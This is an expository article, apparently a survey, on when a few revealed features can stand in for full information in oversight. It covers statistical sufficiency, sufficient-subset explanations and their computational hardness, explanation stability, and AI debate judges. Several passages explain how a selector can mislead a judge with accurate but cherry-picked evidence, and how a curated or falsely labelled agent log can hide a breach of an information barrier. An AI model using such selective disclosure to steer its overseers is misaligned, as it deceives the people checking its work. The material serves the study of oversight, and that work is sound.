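# When a small subset of revealed features can stand in for full information in oversight

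## What would it mean for a few features to stand in for full information?

An overseer, or judge, is a person or a model that must reach a verdict on a case, such as whether a bank should grant a loan, whether a summary agrees with the article behind it, or whether an AI system stayed within its instructions. Often the judge cannot read all the facts that bear on the verdict and relies on a selector, which is whoever or whatever picks the facts the judge sees. A selector could be a lawyer arguing for a client, a program that highlights the words behind a classifier's output, or either of two debaters who bring up points for their own side. The question in all these arrangements is when the judge would reach the same verdict from the selected facts as from all of them.

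Several fields have worked on parts of this question. In the 1920s, statisticians asked when a short summary can replace a body of data. In the 1950s, decision theorists asked when one source of information is at least as good as another. More recently, computer scientists have asked which parts of an input are enough to determine a classifier's output, and AI safety researchers have asked whether a debate between two AI systems could lead a judge with little time to the right answer. These fields use "sufficient" in different senses, and facts that are sufficient in one sense can be far from sufficient in another.

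### The judge's own verdict as the standard

A feature is one checkable piece of information about a case, such as a pixel, a sentence or a test result. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) give a simple mathematical model of a judge who sees only some of the features. A world *w* is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of that list. In the example that inspired the model, the features are the pixels of a handwritten digit and the question is which digit it is. Two debaters know the whole list and take turns revealing true features, but the judge has patience for only 2*N* of them. With unlimited patience, the judge would answer *f(w)*.

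The standard is the full-information judgment, the verdict that the same judge would reach after correctly taking in every feature. In the model this verdict is true by definition, but elsewhere it may be wrong. For example, a bank may approve every applicant who passes at least six of ten checks, and an applicant who passes eight may still default. Approving that applicant was the full-information judgment, and the mistake came from the bank's rule, not from anything a selector left out. Using the judge's own verdict as the standard separates errors in the judge's rule from errors caused by leaving features out, but it also means that a judge can meet the standard every time and still be a poor overseer.

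The record may also lack the deciding fact. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, holds that a record is sufficient to answer a question only if some procedure can recover the true answer from the record's content. In his example, one AI agent in an organisation may read confidential deal documents, and another may send messages to a trading desk. A plain log lists the reads and sends, all permitted, but does not show whether information from a document ended up in a message. An auditor who reads every line therefore cannot tell whether the barrier between the two agents held, and more lines of the same kind would not help. Janssen adds that even a record containing the needed links can mislead if somebody has curated it or entered false labels.

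### Four kinds of sufficiency

The oldest notion is the sufficient statistic. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) describes the purpose of statistics as reducing data that "by its mere bulk is incapable of entering the mind" to a few numbers that carry, ideally, all the relevant information in it. A statistic is any number computed from a sample. It is sufficient for an unknown quantity when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about that quantity. Fisher compares two ways to estimate the spread of a normally distributed population, averaging the absolute deviations from the mean and averaging their squares. Both would give the right answer if applied to the whole population. On a sample, the average of the squares keeps all the information about the spread, but the average of the absolute deviations loses some, so it needs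 about 14% more observations to be as accurate.

Suppose each of the bank's ten checks passes independently at the same unknown rate, which reflects how reliable the applicant is. The number of passes is then a sufficient statistic for that rate, so knowing which checks passed adds no information about it. This assumes the checks are alike. If one of them tests for fraud and matters more than the rest, the count alone loses information.

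A sufficient statistic keeps all the information about the unknown quantity, whether or not anyone will act on it, while decision theory judges information by its use in decisions. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used "experiment" for any procedure whose outcome probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with A any expected losses she could attain with B. A is sufficient for B if someone who knows only A's outcome, and not the state, could use a random draw to produce an outcome with the same distribution as B's. For example, a bank with all ten results can discard five at random, so ten results are sufficient for a random five. Blackwell proved that sufficiency in this sense makes A more informative, and proved the converse for cases with only two possible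 states. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* credits him, and later the statistician Lucien Le Cam, with the equivalence of the two criteria.

Evidence that will serve one decision need not suffice for every decision problem. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, introduced weaker comparisons that cover only problems with a limited number of choices. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study of language models that grade other models' output, consider a single verdict. On their account, a summary of the situation is adequate if it never combines two situations that deserve different verdicts. Situations with the same verdict can be merged, so an adequate summary can be very short. The bank only needs to know whether at least six checks passed. That answer would not be enough for a second bank that lends only at seven passes.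 There are also approximate versions, which let the evidence fall short by a set tolerance. Heyer (1969), in *Erschöpftheit und Invarianz beim Vergleich von Experimenten*, connected one such notion, ε-informativity, to both Blackwell's comparison and classical sufficiency.

To produce either the count of passes or the single yes or no, somebody must read all ten results, and a judge without time to read them has to trust whoever did. If the judge is shown a subset of the original features instead, the judge can check each one.

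A sufficient subset is a set of features that determines the verdict whatever the remaining features are. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of an admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features. It rejects a student who does well on two of them but has a poor entrance exam and poor grades. The exam and grades are sufficient because, as Darwiche and Hirth (2020) put it in *On the Reasons Behind Decisions*, the decision will stick even if the other characteristics were different. Both papers also require that no smaller part of the subset be sufficient, and finding such minimal subsets is itself a computational problem.

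For the bank, any six passes are a sufficient subset for approval, and any five failures are a sufficient subset for rejection. Which subset is sufficient depends on the applicant. One may earn approval on checks one to six and another on checks five to ten, but the bank counts passes the same way for everyone.

A probabilistically sufficient subset fixes the verdict with at least a stated probability. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) requires that a random completion of the missing features leave the output unchanged with probability at least δ, and setting δ to 1 gives the exact notion. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) considers a case from a small decision tree with three features, where the first and third together guarantee the output. The third alone preserves it in 15 out of 16 completions, or 93.75%, so it is sufficient by itself if the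 threshold is 93%.

Such a figure depends on an assumption about the unseen features. If each unseen check passes with probability 1/2, approval after five passes is right with probability 31/32, or about 97%, because it is wrong only when all five hidden checks fail. If each hidden check passes only one time in five, the probability drops to about 67%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a local version of the figure, which holds for the case in hand, from a global one, which averages over all cases and can therefore be high even when approval is unreliable in some of them.

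A stable decision can still be a low-confidence one. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the same-decision probability, the chance that the full set of features would lead to the same output, from the expected prediction, which averages the model's score over the possible values of the unrevealed features. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a model that scored 0.51 whatever those values were would have a same-decision probability of 1 but an expected prediction of only 0.51.

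### Sufficient for the model or for the truth

Most work on sufficient subsets concerns the output of a classifier, and a set of features can determine that output without bearing on the right answer. Suppose a loan model ignores the ten checks and approves everyone from certain postcodes. The postcode is then a sufficient subset for the model's output. An overseer who sees it can explain the model's decision but can't tell whether six checks passed, and so can't tell whether the applicant should get the loan.

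The two questions share some obstacles. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies cases that can contain one another, such as texts and molecules. A review that reads "great" is positive and a review that reads "not great" is negative, yet the second contains the first. So the word "great" cannot guarantee a positive label, even when it is the entire review. This cannot happen with a fixed list of features, such as ten checks, because one complete file is never part of another, so the whole file is always enough to guarantee its own label. Weinbauer and colleagues also ran their test on the labels in the data rather than on a classifier's outputs. In nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment-labelled text, they found items contained in a differently labelled item. Even a classifier that got all those labels right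 would have outputs that no selected part of the input could guarantee. A better explanation method would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the task itself.

### The same five passes under two selection rules

Now suppose each of the bank's ten checks passes with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of results, 386 contain at least six passes, so before seeing any results the judge should put the chance that approval is right at about 38%. The judge has time for five checks.

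Suppose first that a lottery picks the five, and all five pass. Approval is then right with probability 31/32, about 97%.

Suppose instead that an advocate for the applicant picks which results to show. He has seen all ten, and whenever at least five are passes, he shows five passes chosen at random. The judge again sees five genuine passes, but the advocate can do this in 638 of the 1,024 patterns. In 386 of them the applicant has six or more passes, and in the other 252 exactly five, which is one too few. Approval is therefore right with probability 386/638, about 61%.

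The evidence is identical and only the selection rule differs. A lottery reveals five passes only once in 32 tries, and when it does, the applicant probably has several more. The advocate can show five passes for 62% of applicants, including every one who has exactly five and should be refused. Checking the five results for accuracy would not help the judge, because they are accurate.

Small changes in the rule also matter. The advocate might instead go down the list in order and show the first five passes he finds. If he shows checks one to five, the judge learns nothing about the other five, and the probability is back at 31/32. If he shows checks six to ten, the first five must all have failed, and approval is certainly wrong. Under this rule, the judge learns something from which checks the advocate shows, beyond the fact that they passed.

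### Naive and sceptical judges

A judge who answers 97% in both situations is selection-naive, meaning she treats the revealed features as if they were picked at random. A sceptical judge also draws conclusions from how the features were chosen and what was left out, so she answers 61% when the advocate chose them. Either attitude can lead to a wrong answer. A sceptic who suspects an advocate when the features were picked at random will answer 61% when she should answer 97%.

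Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* describes the same contrast as reasoning in a naive space, which contains only the possible states of the world, or in a sophisticated space, which pairs each state with what the informant would say in it. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it. A contestant who reasons in the naive space concludes that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. One who reasons in the sophisticated space takes into account that the host will never reveal the car, and finds that switching wins two times out of three.

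A judge may ignore the selection rule exactly when the display she saw was equally likely in every state of the world compatible with it. The lottery meets this condition because it picks any particular five checks with probability 1/252, whatever their results. The advocate violates it because he shows a given set of five passes with certainty if the applicant has no other passes, but with probability 1/252 if all ten checks passed. Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition holds rather infrequently, and that in some settings no selection rule could satisfy it.

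Naive reasoning can go wrong even when the selector has no stake in the outcome. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and reports either that the result is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 or that it is among 3, 4, 5 and 6. When both reports would be true, a coin flip decides between them. After hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4", a listener should give the number 3 a probability of 1/6, rather than the 1/4 that naive reasoning suggests, because a roll of 3 leads to that report only half the time, while a roll of 1 or 2 always does.

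A sceptical judge needs some idea of the selection rule, but may have only a suspicion. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) describes a drug regulator who receives trial data from a researcher who used an unusual rule for when to stop the trial. Normally, if a stopping rule depends only on the reported data, knowing the rule gives him no further evidence about the drug. But he suspects that she ran an unreported pilot study and would have risked such a rule only if the pilot had gone badly, so he treats her choice of rule as evidence against the drug. The economic theory of strategic disclosure covers what happens when the selector foresees this kind of inference.

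Kovařík and Carey model a judge who updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that debaters chose it for a purpose, so their results apply to a selection-naive judge.

### What no judge can recover

The sceptical judge in the loan example is better calibrated than the naive one, but she still does not know which applicants to refuse. When the advocate picks at random among the passes, an applicant with five passes and an applicant with ten look the same to her. If she approves everyone with this display, on average 252 of every 638 approvals will be wrong, and a cleverer judge with the same display would do no better. More generally, the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no judge, however skilled, can recover a distinction that is missing from her input.

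Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the judge is a language model. A user asked an AI assistant what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. When the judge saw only this reply, it found no fault in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply would read the same whether or not the passages contained a price, so its wording could not have exposed the error. A judge also draws on her own knowledge, and one who knew the building trade might have been suspicious, but Kumar and colleagues regard that knowledge as a partial and unreliable source.

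If there is a remedy, it is to change what the judge sees. If she had time for six checks, the advocate could show six passes for every applicant who has them, and six passes guarantee approval whatever the other four results are. It would no longer matter who chose the six or why, and the naive judge and the sceptical judge would agree. Someone arguing against the loan can already settle the decision with five checks, since five failures make six passes impossible. Probabilistic sufficiency doesn't protect the judge from selective disclosure, because the figure of 31/32 assumed that the hidden checks were a random sample. When an advocate picks out the passes to show, the hidden checks contain more than their share of failures.

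## How small can a sufficient subset be, and can it be found?

The bank in the loan example can approve a sound applicant on six results out of ten. Under some rules a much smaller share of the features is enough, and under others all of them are needed. Computer scientists call a sufficient subset a certificate. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) writes Cert(*f*, *x*) for the size of the smallest certificate for a rule *f* and a case *x*. The rule's certificate complexity, Cert(*f*), is the largest of these sizes over all cases. It is the number of features that a selector who knows everything would have to show in the worst case.

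### Four rules

A safety checklist with *K* items follows the AND rule, because the site passes only if every item does. Proving that the site passes takes all *K* items, since any hidden item could be a failure, but one failed item proves that it fails. Parity is whether the number of yes answers is odd. For example, if *K* switches control one lamp and flipping any of them turns it on or off, a judge who has seen all the switches but one still can't tell whether the lamp is on. Under majority rule with 101 votes, 51 votes for one side settle the result.

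| Rule | Features needed to prove "yes" | Features needed to prove "no" |
|---|---|---|
| AND of *K* features | *K* | 1 |
| Parity of *K* features | *K* | *K* |
| Majority of *K* features (*K* odd) | (*K* + 1)/2 | (*K* + 1)/2 |
| Loan (at least six passes in ten) | 6 | 5 |

The size of a certificate therefore depends on the rule and on which answer is true. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a rule called Tribes in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. Suppose 20 projects have five reviewers each, and a programme goes ahead only if every project has at least one reviewer in favour. Proving that the programme goes ahead takes 20 of the 100 reviews, one favourable review per project, while proving that it does not takes only the five unfavourable reviews of a single project.

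A certificate for "yes" and a certificate for "no" must contradict each other on at least one feature. Otherwise a single case could contain both, and the rule would have to give it two verdicts. In the loan rule, for example, six passes and five failures cannot fit into ten checks. So if two advocates present apparent proofs of opposite verdicts on the same case, they must disagree about some feature, and the judge can catch at least one of them in a false statement by checking that feature.

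As Kayal and colleagues note, certifying an answer is no harder than computing it, and it can be much easier. An inspector who must find the one failed item among 100 without a hint will read about 50 items on average and all 100 at worst. A selector who knows where it is can show it to her at once. But if she must determine parity, meaning whether the number of failed items is odd or even, a selector can't reduce her reading because she has to check every item.

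### From rules to classifiers

A trained classifier is also a rule, though it can seldom be stated in a line. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. Those two features are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Other researchers call such a set a prime implicant explanation or an abductive explanation, usually requiring that it contain no unnecessary features.

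A sufficient set can be minimal in two senses. It is subset-minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal, or smallest, if no other sufficient set has fewer features. A subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose an archive holds 1,024 files, all in order. A ten-digit binary code selects one of them, and the verdict is whether that file is in order. The ten digits and the selected file make a sufficient subset of 11 features. The 1,024 files without the code are also sufficient, and they are subset-minimal because the code might select any file that was missing.

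Blanc and colleagues state more generally that a subset-minimal certificate can grow in proportion to the number of features, *n*, even when the rule's certificate complexity grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A rule is monotone if changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a "yes" verdict into a "no". Every subset-minimal certificate for a monotone rule is at most as large as the rule's certificate complexity, so this gap cannot arise. The loan rule is monotone, but the archive rule is not, since changing a digit of the code may lead to a worse file.

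### Removing one feature at a time

Most methods for neural networks settle for a subset-minimal set because a simple procedure finds one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with all the features and tries removing each one in turn. After each removal, a verifier, a program that can prove statements about all permitted completions at once, checks whether the prediction is still fixed. If it is, the feature stays out for good. Otherwise, the feature is put back before the next one is tried.

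Suppose an applicant passed checks one to eight and failed the last two. Removing check one leaves seven visible passes, and removing check two leaves six, so both can go. Removing check three would leave only five, too few to guarantee approval because the three hidden checks might all be failures, so check three goes back. The same happens with checks four to eight. The two failures can go because they don't support approval. After ten questions to the verifier, the six passes on checks three to eight remain.

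One round is enough because a sufficient subset stays sufficient when it gains features. If check three was needed to fix the verdict when more results were visible, it will still be needed when fewer are. But the result can depend heavily on the order in which features are tried. In the archive, a program that tries to remove the digits of the code first will remove all ten and be left with 1,024 files, while one that starts with the files will be left with 11 features.

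Verifiers for neural networks commonly pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers, because a continuous feature has infinitely many values and a verifier cannot try every completion. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network with three inputs. Inputs of 0, 1 and 1 give class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. Now suppose the first input can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed. One hidden unit adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives class 1 a score between 15 and 22 and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. Class 2 wins whatever the first input is, so the second and third inputs are sufficient together, and the third is also sufficient alone.

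The procedure can fail for probabilistically sufficient subsets. Suppose someone rolls two ten-sided dice, and the verdict is "yes" unless exactly one of them shows a 1. In this roll both show a 1, so the verdict is "yes". If the judge sees only one die, the probability of "yes" is 10%, because the other die would also have to show a 1. If she sees neither, it is 82%. A judge who requires 80% therefore doesn't need to see either die, but the procedure stops with both because removing just one lowers the probability to 10%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* confirms that removing features one at a time does not always lead to a subset-minimal set when the probability concerns a single case. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids this problem for decision trees by using a related criterion that a set still meets when features are added to it.

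### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Finding the smallest sufficient subset takes two nested searches, one through the possible subsets and, for each subset, one through the completions that might overturn the verdict. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard this is for several kinds of model. For a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, a computer can find the smallest subset in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For decision trees the task is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete ("sigma-two-P"). This class contains questions of the form "is there a subset such that every completion gives the same output?", and most experts believe that its hardest problems would remain hard even for a machine that could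 answer any NP question in one step. Even checking a single proposed subset is coNP-complete for these networks, so no fast general method exists for that either unless P = NP.

Finding a sufficient set is still hard when the set may be somewhat larger than necessary. Showing all *n* features gives a set at most *n* times larger than the smallest one, and Blanc and colleagues prove that it is hard to do much better. For any small constant ε, distinguishing a case that has a certificate of size *k* from one whose certificates all exceed *k* · *n*^(1−ε) is as hard as the Σ₂ᵖ problems. They also prove that a weaker goal is achievable, in which the set need only be small relative to the rule's worst case, Cert(*f*), rather than to the best set for the case at hand. A randomised algorithm with access to an NP solver can find a certificate whose size is at most a constant times Cert(*f*)⁵. This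 result matters in theory, and NP solvers often do well in practice, but the bound is too loose to be much use to a human reader, since a Cert(*f*) of six already allows a constant times 7,776 features.

The probabilistic version is no easier. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the case where a fair coin decides each hidden feature, and call a subset that meets the threshold δ a δ-relevant set. For 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching for a subset and the PP part from counting the completions that preserve the output. Random sampling can replace the exact count if a small margin of error around δ is acceptable. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of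 the smallest, for any constant α > 0, where *d* is the number of features.

Sets that only need to work on average are easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that adding features to a set never lowers the average probability of preserving the output, so removing features one at a time leads to a subset-minimal set. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time even for neural networks. The same task is NP-hard for a single decision, which is what an overseer usually has to review.

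A selector who can only ask for the classifier's output on altered inputs must also ask a minimum number of questions. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) derives this minimum by counting candidate subsets, since a yes-or-no answer can at best halve their number. If any six of 1,000 features might be the certificate, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ candidates, so a method that is sure to find the right one needs at least about 50 questions.

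### Faster methods and their price

These hardness results all concern worst cases, and researchers have found ways to do better on particular networks. Bassan and colleagues (2025) speed up the verifier by giving it a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the resulting error, so the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original's output. Any subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program runs the original network on the completion that caused the failure. If the original's prediction changes too, the feature being considered for removal has to stay. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

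On three sets of images, this reduced average computing time by 41% for handwritten digits (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36% for photographs of everyday objects and animals, and 56% for traffic signs (from about 6.5 hours to under three). With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the method's explanations averaged 204 pixels, against 409 for the standard procedure. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so the smaller explanations still covered about a quarter of the image.

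Another approach is to build the classifier so that small subsets are easier to find. A neural additive model uses a separate small network to score each feature, then adds the scores. Hiding a feature can then lower the total by only a limited amount, which does not depend on the other features. Suppose an applicant's total is 6.5 points above the cut-off, and hiding each of five features could lower it by up to 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points. One smallest sufficient subset consists of the features worth 5 and 4, since hiding the rest can lower the total by at most 4 points. The standard procedure, taking the features in that order, would drop the first, keep the next two, drop the fourth and keep the fifth, ending with three features, none of which it could remove.

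Bassan and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to rank the features by the damage they could do, then find the cut-off by binary search. On a breast cancer dataset, their smallest subsets had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to find. The standard procedure, with either of two feature orderings, returned about 16 features and took more than ten minutes. On a dataset of home-equity loans, their subsets had 5.6 features, compared with 15.6 and 9.5 for the standard procedure with the two orderings, but their method was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 and 250.

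Replacing the verifier with sampling is much faster, but it no longer guarantees that the subset is sufficient. When Bassan and colleagues tested 1,000 evenly spaced values instead of verifying, they obtained subsets in five to seven seconds. These were smaller than the verified subsets, but only 31% were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on the home-equity loans, so they may have been smaller because they left out features that matter. The 2025 paper found the same problem with Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that rely on sampling. At best, on the handwritten digits, 25% of the Anchors subsets were sufficient, and on the photographs none of the SIS subsets were.

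Additive models cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a large loan may be risky only if the applicant's income is low. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, allow each part of the model to depend on several features at once. They prove that this makes finding the smallest sufficient subset Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each part depends on at most a fixed number of features.

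They offer two solutions. If the interacting features fall into small separate groups, the method for additive models works on the groups and still finds the smallest subset. Otherwise, they require a stricter kind of sufficiency, under which the verdict must hold even if different parts of the model assume different values for the same hidden feature. In their example, two parts share a hidden feature that is either 0 or 1. Their scores are −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1. The stricter test rejects the subset because it also lets the first part assume 0 while the second assumes 1, which gives an impossible total of −4. Any subset that passes is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist.

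Their tests covered nine datasets with 8 to 30 features. For one heart patient, the strict method returned five features, including the type of chest pain and the resting electrocardiogram, where the standard procedure returned eight. Interactions also slowed the search. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the search took an average of 1.7 seconds per case for an additive model and 243 seconds for a model with separate groups and pairwise interactions. Allowing interactions among up to four features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the program then finished only 32% of cases within an hour. On the heart data, pairwise interactions made the search more than 100 times slower and did not improve accuracy. Verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks, so none of these guarantees is available for the largest models in use.

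### Which completions should count?

A common objection to sufficient subsets is that they have to account for inputs that never occur. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that most formal work treats every input as possible, which would include a record that lists a patient as both male and pregnant. A subset may need extra features only to cover such records.

The objection is right about the direction of the effect. Excluding impossible inputs leaves fewer completions that could change the verdict, so every sufficient subset stays sufficient and some smaller subsets may become sufficient. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that reasons are at least as short as before and sometimes shorter. Suppose nobody can pass the bank's first check, for audited accounts, without also passing its second, for filed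 accounts. Then passes on checks one, three, four, five and six guarantee approval, because passing check one implies passing check two, which makes six passes. According to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), ignoring dependencies between features can also produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant.

This is a good reply for an overseer if she can confirm the constraint herself, but often someone has to infer it from data. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that inferred constraints lead to smaller explanations but calls inferring them a major difficulty. A pattern that held in every past file may also fail in the next. An easier option, which *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* also considers, is to require only that the subset determine the verdict across a sample of known cases. But in a small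 sample, almost any subset can look sufficient. If only one past applicant had a certain postcode and date of birth, those two facts determine the verdict in the sample even if they have nothing to do with creditworthiness.

Much of the work on neural networks also restricts the completions by letting hidden features move only a little from their actual values. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous features in the heart data range over all values seen in training, instead of a small neighbourhood, the average subset grew from 29% to 61% of the features, or from about four to eight out of 13.

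The smaller sets are a poor substitute for full information, however, because the neighbourhood is centred on values that the judge has not seen. She could use the guarantee only if she already knew roughly what those values were. On a diabetes dataset with eight measurements per patient, Refaeli and colleagues let each hidden measurement vary by a tenth of a standard deviation and found by exhaustive search that the smallest sufficient subset had 0.62 features on average. The smallest subset must therefore have been empty for at least 38% of patients. For those patients, small changes to the measurements would not affect the model's prediction, but a judge who sees no features can't tell what the prediction is.

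Probabilistic sufficiency answers the objection more directly because it gives unlikely completions little weight. How much it shrinks the subset depends on the rule. With 1,001 votes, proving a majority takes 501 votes for one side. If every hidden vote is a fair coin flip, revealing 58 votes for one side gives that side a 97% chance of winning, provided nobody chose to reveal those 58 because of how they went. For parity, the subset doesn't shrink at all, because under the same assumption a judge who has seen 1,000 of 1,001 features still has only an even chance of being right.

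## Does the verdict hold when more features are revealed?

Tools that explain a classifier's output seldom prove that the features they highlight are sufficient. Their users more often blank out all the other features and check whether the output stays the same. Even if a subset passes this check, revealing a few more features can change the output. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that an image classifier labels "goldfish". The classifier gives the same label when it receives only the quarter of the picture that an explanation method ranked as most important. Adding one more square of the photograph changes the label to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

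The same can happen with the bank's ten checks. Suppose the judge approves whenever at least 60% of the results she sees are passes, which is the bank's own rule for a complete file. An applicant with six passes and four failures would therefore be approved on full information. If a selector shows the judge three of the passes, she approves. If she then sees the four failures, she has three passes out of seven and refuses. When she sees the last three passes, she approves again.

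### Adding a few features or withholding a few

Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if the verdict stays the same whichever further features of the case the classifier receives. Stability is less demanding than sufficiency, because the verdict only has to hold for the hidden features' actual values. If a classifier treats a blank as an ordinary value, such as a black pixel, every sufficient subset is also stable, because each partly revealed case is one of the completions for which the subset already guarantees the verdict.

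Checking stability in full is rarely practical. With 64 squares in a picture and 16 in the explanation, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to reveal some of the rest, or about 280 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore use two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius *r* means that adding any *r* or fewer features to the explanation leaves the verdict unchanged. In the loan example, it holds up to radius 2, since three passes and two failures still make exactly 60%, but fails at radius 3. Decremental stability with radius *r* means that, starting with every feature revealed, withholding any *r* or fewer of those outside the explanation leaves the verdict unchanged. In the loan example, it fails even at radius 1, because withholding one of the other three passes leaves five passes out of nine, or 56%.

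Xue and colleagues guarantee these properties by changing the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, runs the original classifier on many copies of the input and averages the class probabilities. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ and blanks it otherwise. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, a fraction λ of the total, so the average probability of any class changes by at most λ. Each added feature can therefore reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up by at most 2λ. If the lead is *g*, adding fewer than *g*/(2λ) features cannot change the verdict.

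Since the lead cannot exceed 1, the method cannot certify a radius above 1/(2λ). Keeping half the features allows a radius of at most one, and keeping an eighth allows at most four. But if the explanation consists of 16 squares and each copy keeps an eighth of them, the classifier sees only two of those squares on average. In tests on photographs and tweets, accuracy fell as λ fell, most of all for ResNet50, an image classifier with an older design than the other two models. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, they often found none even when adding up to half the input, far more than the method could certify.

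### Estimating how often the verdict survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often the verdict survives when more features are revealed. Their stability rate at radius *r* is the probability that the verdict stays the same after adding a set of features drawn at random from all sets of up to *r* hidden ones. They call this soft stability, while hard stability requires the verdict to stay the same for every such set. In the loan example, there are 64 ways to add up to three of the seven hidden results, including adding none. Only the four sets made up of three failures lead to a refusal, so the stability rate at radius 3 is 60/64, or about 94%.

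For a larger input, they estimate the rate by sampling. They draw *N* random additions, run the classifier on each and record the share that leaves the prediction unchanged. With

*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 150 samples, however many features the input has. Cutting the margin of error to 0.01 takes about 15,000. The method works with any classifier, so nobody has to smooth it first.

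Sampling can also support a claim close to hard stability. If at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε) sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all possible additions would change it. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 samples are enough. But this can still allow many exceptions. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 squares and show 49 of them, which leaves about 530,000 ways to add up to three more. If 150 sampled additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then at 90% confidence, up to 1.5% of the possible additions, or about 8,000, could still change it.

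They tested the method on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets, always showing the top quarter of the features. On the photographs, smoothing with λ = 0.25 could certify additions of at most two squares, while sampling gave useful guarantees for much larger additions. For the image classifier Vision Transformer, explanations from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than a random selection. For RoBERTa, a language model that classified the tweets, the methods were hard to distinguish by stability. On DebugML, their research group's blog, Jin and colleagues show a photograph for which an overseer could not have told by looking whether to rely on LIME or SHAP. The two explanations highlight similar regions, but the stability rate at radius 2 is 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

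Smoothing is still useful in this approach. Jin and colleagues write the classifier's output as a sum of contributions from sets of features, where a set contributes only if all its members are visible. Smoothing keeps each feature with probability λ, which multiplies the contribution of a set of *k* features by λᵏ. With λ = 1/2, the contribution of a single feature falls to a half and the contribution of a set of three falls to an eighth. Mild smoothing therefore suppresses the combinations that can let a few extra features overturn a prediction. In their tests, it generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

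Like probabilistic sufficiency, a high stability rate offers little protection when somebody chooses which features to reveal. An opponent of the loan would reveal three failures rather than three results drawn at random, and the judge would refuse the loan whatever the stability rate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

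### Importance scores that change while the prediction does not

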